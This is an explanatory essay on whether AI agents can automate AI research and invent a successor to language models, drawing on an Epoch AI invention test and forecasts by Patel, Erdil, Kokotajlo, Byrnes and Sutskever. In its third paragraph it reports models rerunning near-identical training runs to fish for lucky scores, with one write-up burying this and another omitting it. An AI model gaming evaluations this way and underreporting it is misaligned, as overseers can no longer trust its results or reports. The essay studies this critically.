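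In Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" project, AI agents tried to improve a training program. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, they made real but small improvements by adjusting constants, and even by changing the random seed, where any gain is luck. Karpathy found them "cagey" about open-ended ideas. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is very confident that AI will keep making large gains in engineering, but he writes in the newsletter Import AI that there is little evidence yet of AI having paradigm-shifting insights.

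*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a more direct test by Epoch AI. It tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published but the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on a GPU, the kind of chip that trains AI models, and no internet access. The models had to think of a method, write the code, run the experiments and beat a strong existing method.

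On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. Its method also made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared results after similar running times, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns.

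Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

SDPO improves how developers train language models but does not replace the models themselves. A system that cannot find an improvement of this size is unlikely, on its own, to find a successor to language models. But the test covers only one invention and compares the system with a published human success. Most human researchers given the same budget might also have failed, but nobody tested this. Owen and Bye also think that models a year older would have done far worse. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar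 conclusion from early evidence in two case studies, finding that agents make progress where success is easy to verify but cannot yet do open-ended research.

A month after Epoch AI's test, Patel announced that he had changed his mind in the opposite direction. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in the autumn of 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

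The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has proved theorems but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where laboratories need methods that work and little theory. He thinks many advances come from persistence and from connecting existing ideas. His example is the transformer. Researchers knew before 2017 that attention was a useful mechanism, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

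If Douglas is right, AI that tried every promising combination of known ideas might find some successors sooner. It would help less with the kind Byrnes expects, which needs an idea nobody has had. Byrnes thought language models would be useful for finding that idea, but no more special than earlier research software. He compared the search to that for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had long failed to find but which might still be simple. According to Patel, AI has since produced hundreds of important results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had sought for decades. It can therefore help find ideas that people have missed, at least where a computer can check the answer.

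Whether AI research can be checked in this way is disputed. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argues that most of the work lies in turning vague aims into measures that a system cannot cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggests measures that would suit any paradigm, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. These could identify a better system, but they would be less useful for judging an early idea that does not yet work. Patel also reports that, in a study he did with the Princeton student Jerry Han, better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training since 2019 than better architectures did. A list of landmarks such as the transformer may therefore miss much of what has improved language models.

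In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself for long with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence that it could is too weak to be confident.

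Kokotajlo's and Erdil's views have implications for a change of paradigm, though neither was forecasting one. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and that weaknesses such as the need for so much data would then disappear fairly quickly. In that case, language models might help to find their own successor before returns to research on them had fallen. If Erdil's median date is right, people would probably have at least another decade to find a successor first.

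### Starting behind

Many new technologies start behind and never catch up, but Alexander thinks a successor to the present approach to AI would have an advantage. ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product based on the transformer, came five years after the transformer was invented, but most of that time went into building larger models. The data centres needed for such models now exist, so any laboratory willing to bet on a new approach could immediately train it on a large scale.

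Sutskever argues that the first demonstration of a new approach would need little computing power. He recalls that AlexNet, the image-recognition network behind deep learning's 2012 success, used two GPUs, and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he equates to about two of today's. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run two GPUs for about two months. Those models therefore had enough computing power to make a discovery that takes no more to demonstrate than the transformer did, although training methods like SDPO may need more.

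Patel pointed out in the interview that the transformer became famous only after people tested it at larger and larger scales. A company with 50 ideas may need a lot of computing power to learn which one will keep improving. Sutskever replied that SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and others. It had raised $3 billion, and its larger rivals had to spend much of their money running products for customers. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI alone was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments.

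Byrnes also expects a successor to catch up fast, but his reason is that it would need little computing power and little further research. He guesses that a single gaming GPU could train a human-level system. Once the new approach had done anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take at most 30 person-years of further work. He bases these figures mainly on his views about what the brain computes. A critic on the Alignment Forum, replying to *Foom & Doom 1*, objects that even if intelligence has a simple core, people could take a long time to turn it into working algorithms.

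The time a successor needs to catch up also depends on how fast the leader improves. Suppose a successor can complete tasks only 1% as long as those the best language models can complete, and the language models' time horizons double every 3.6 months. If the successor's horizon doubles every 1.8 months, it catches up in about two years, but if it doubles every three months, it needs ten. Even if language models stop improving, a successor that improves at their old rate still takes two years to reach them. For the delay to be only a few months, as Alexander expects, a successor would have to start much closer to the leader or improve much faster than language models ever have.
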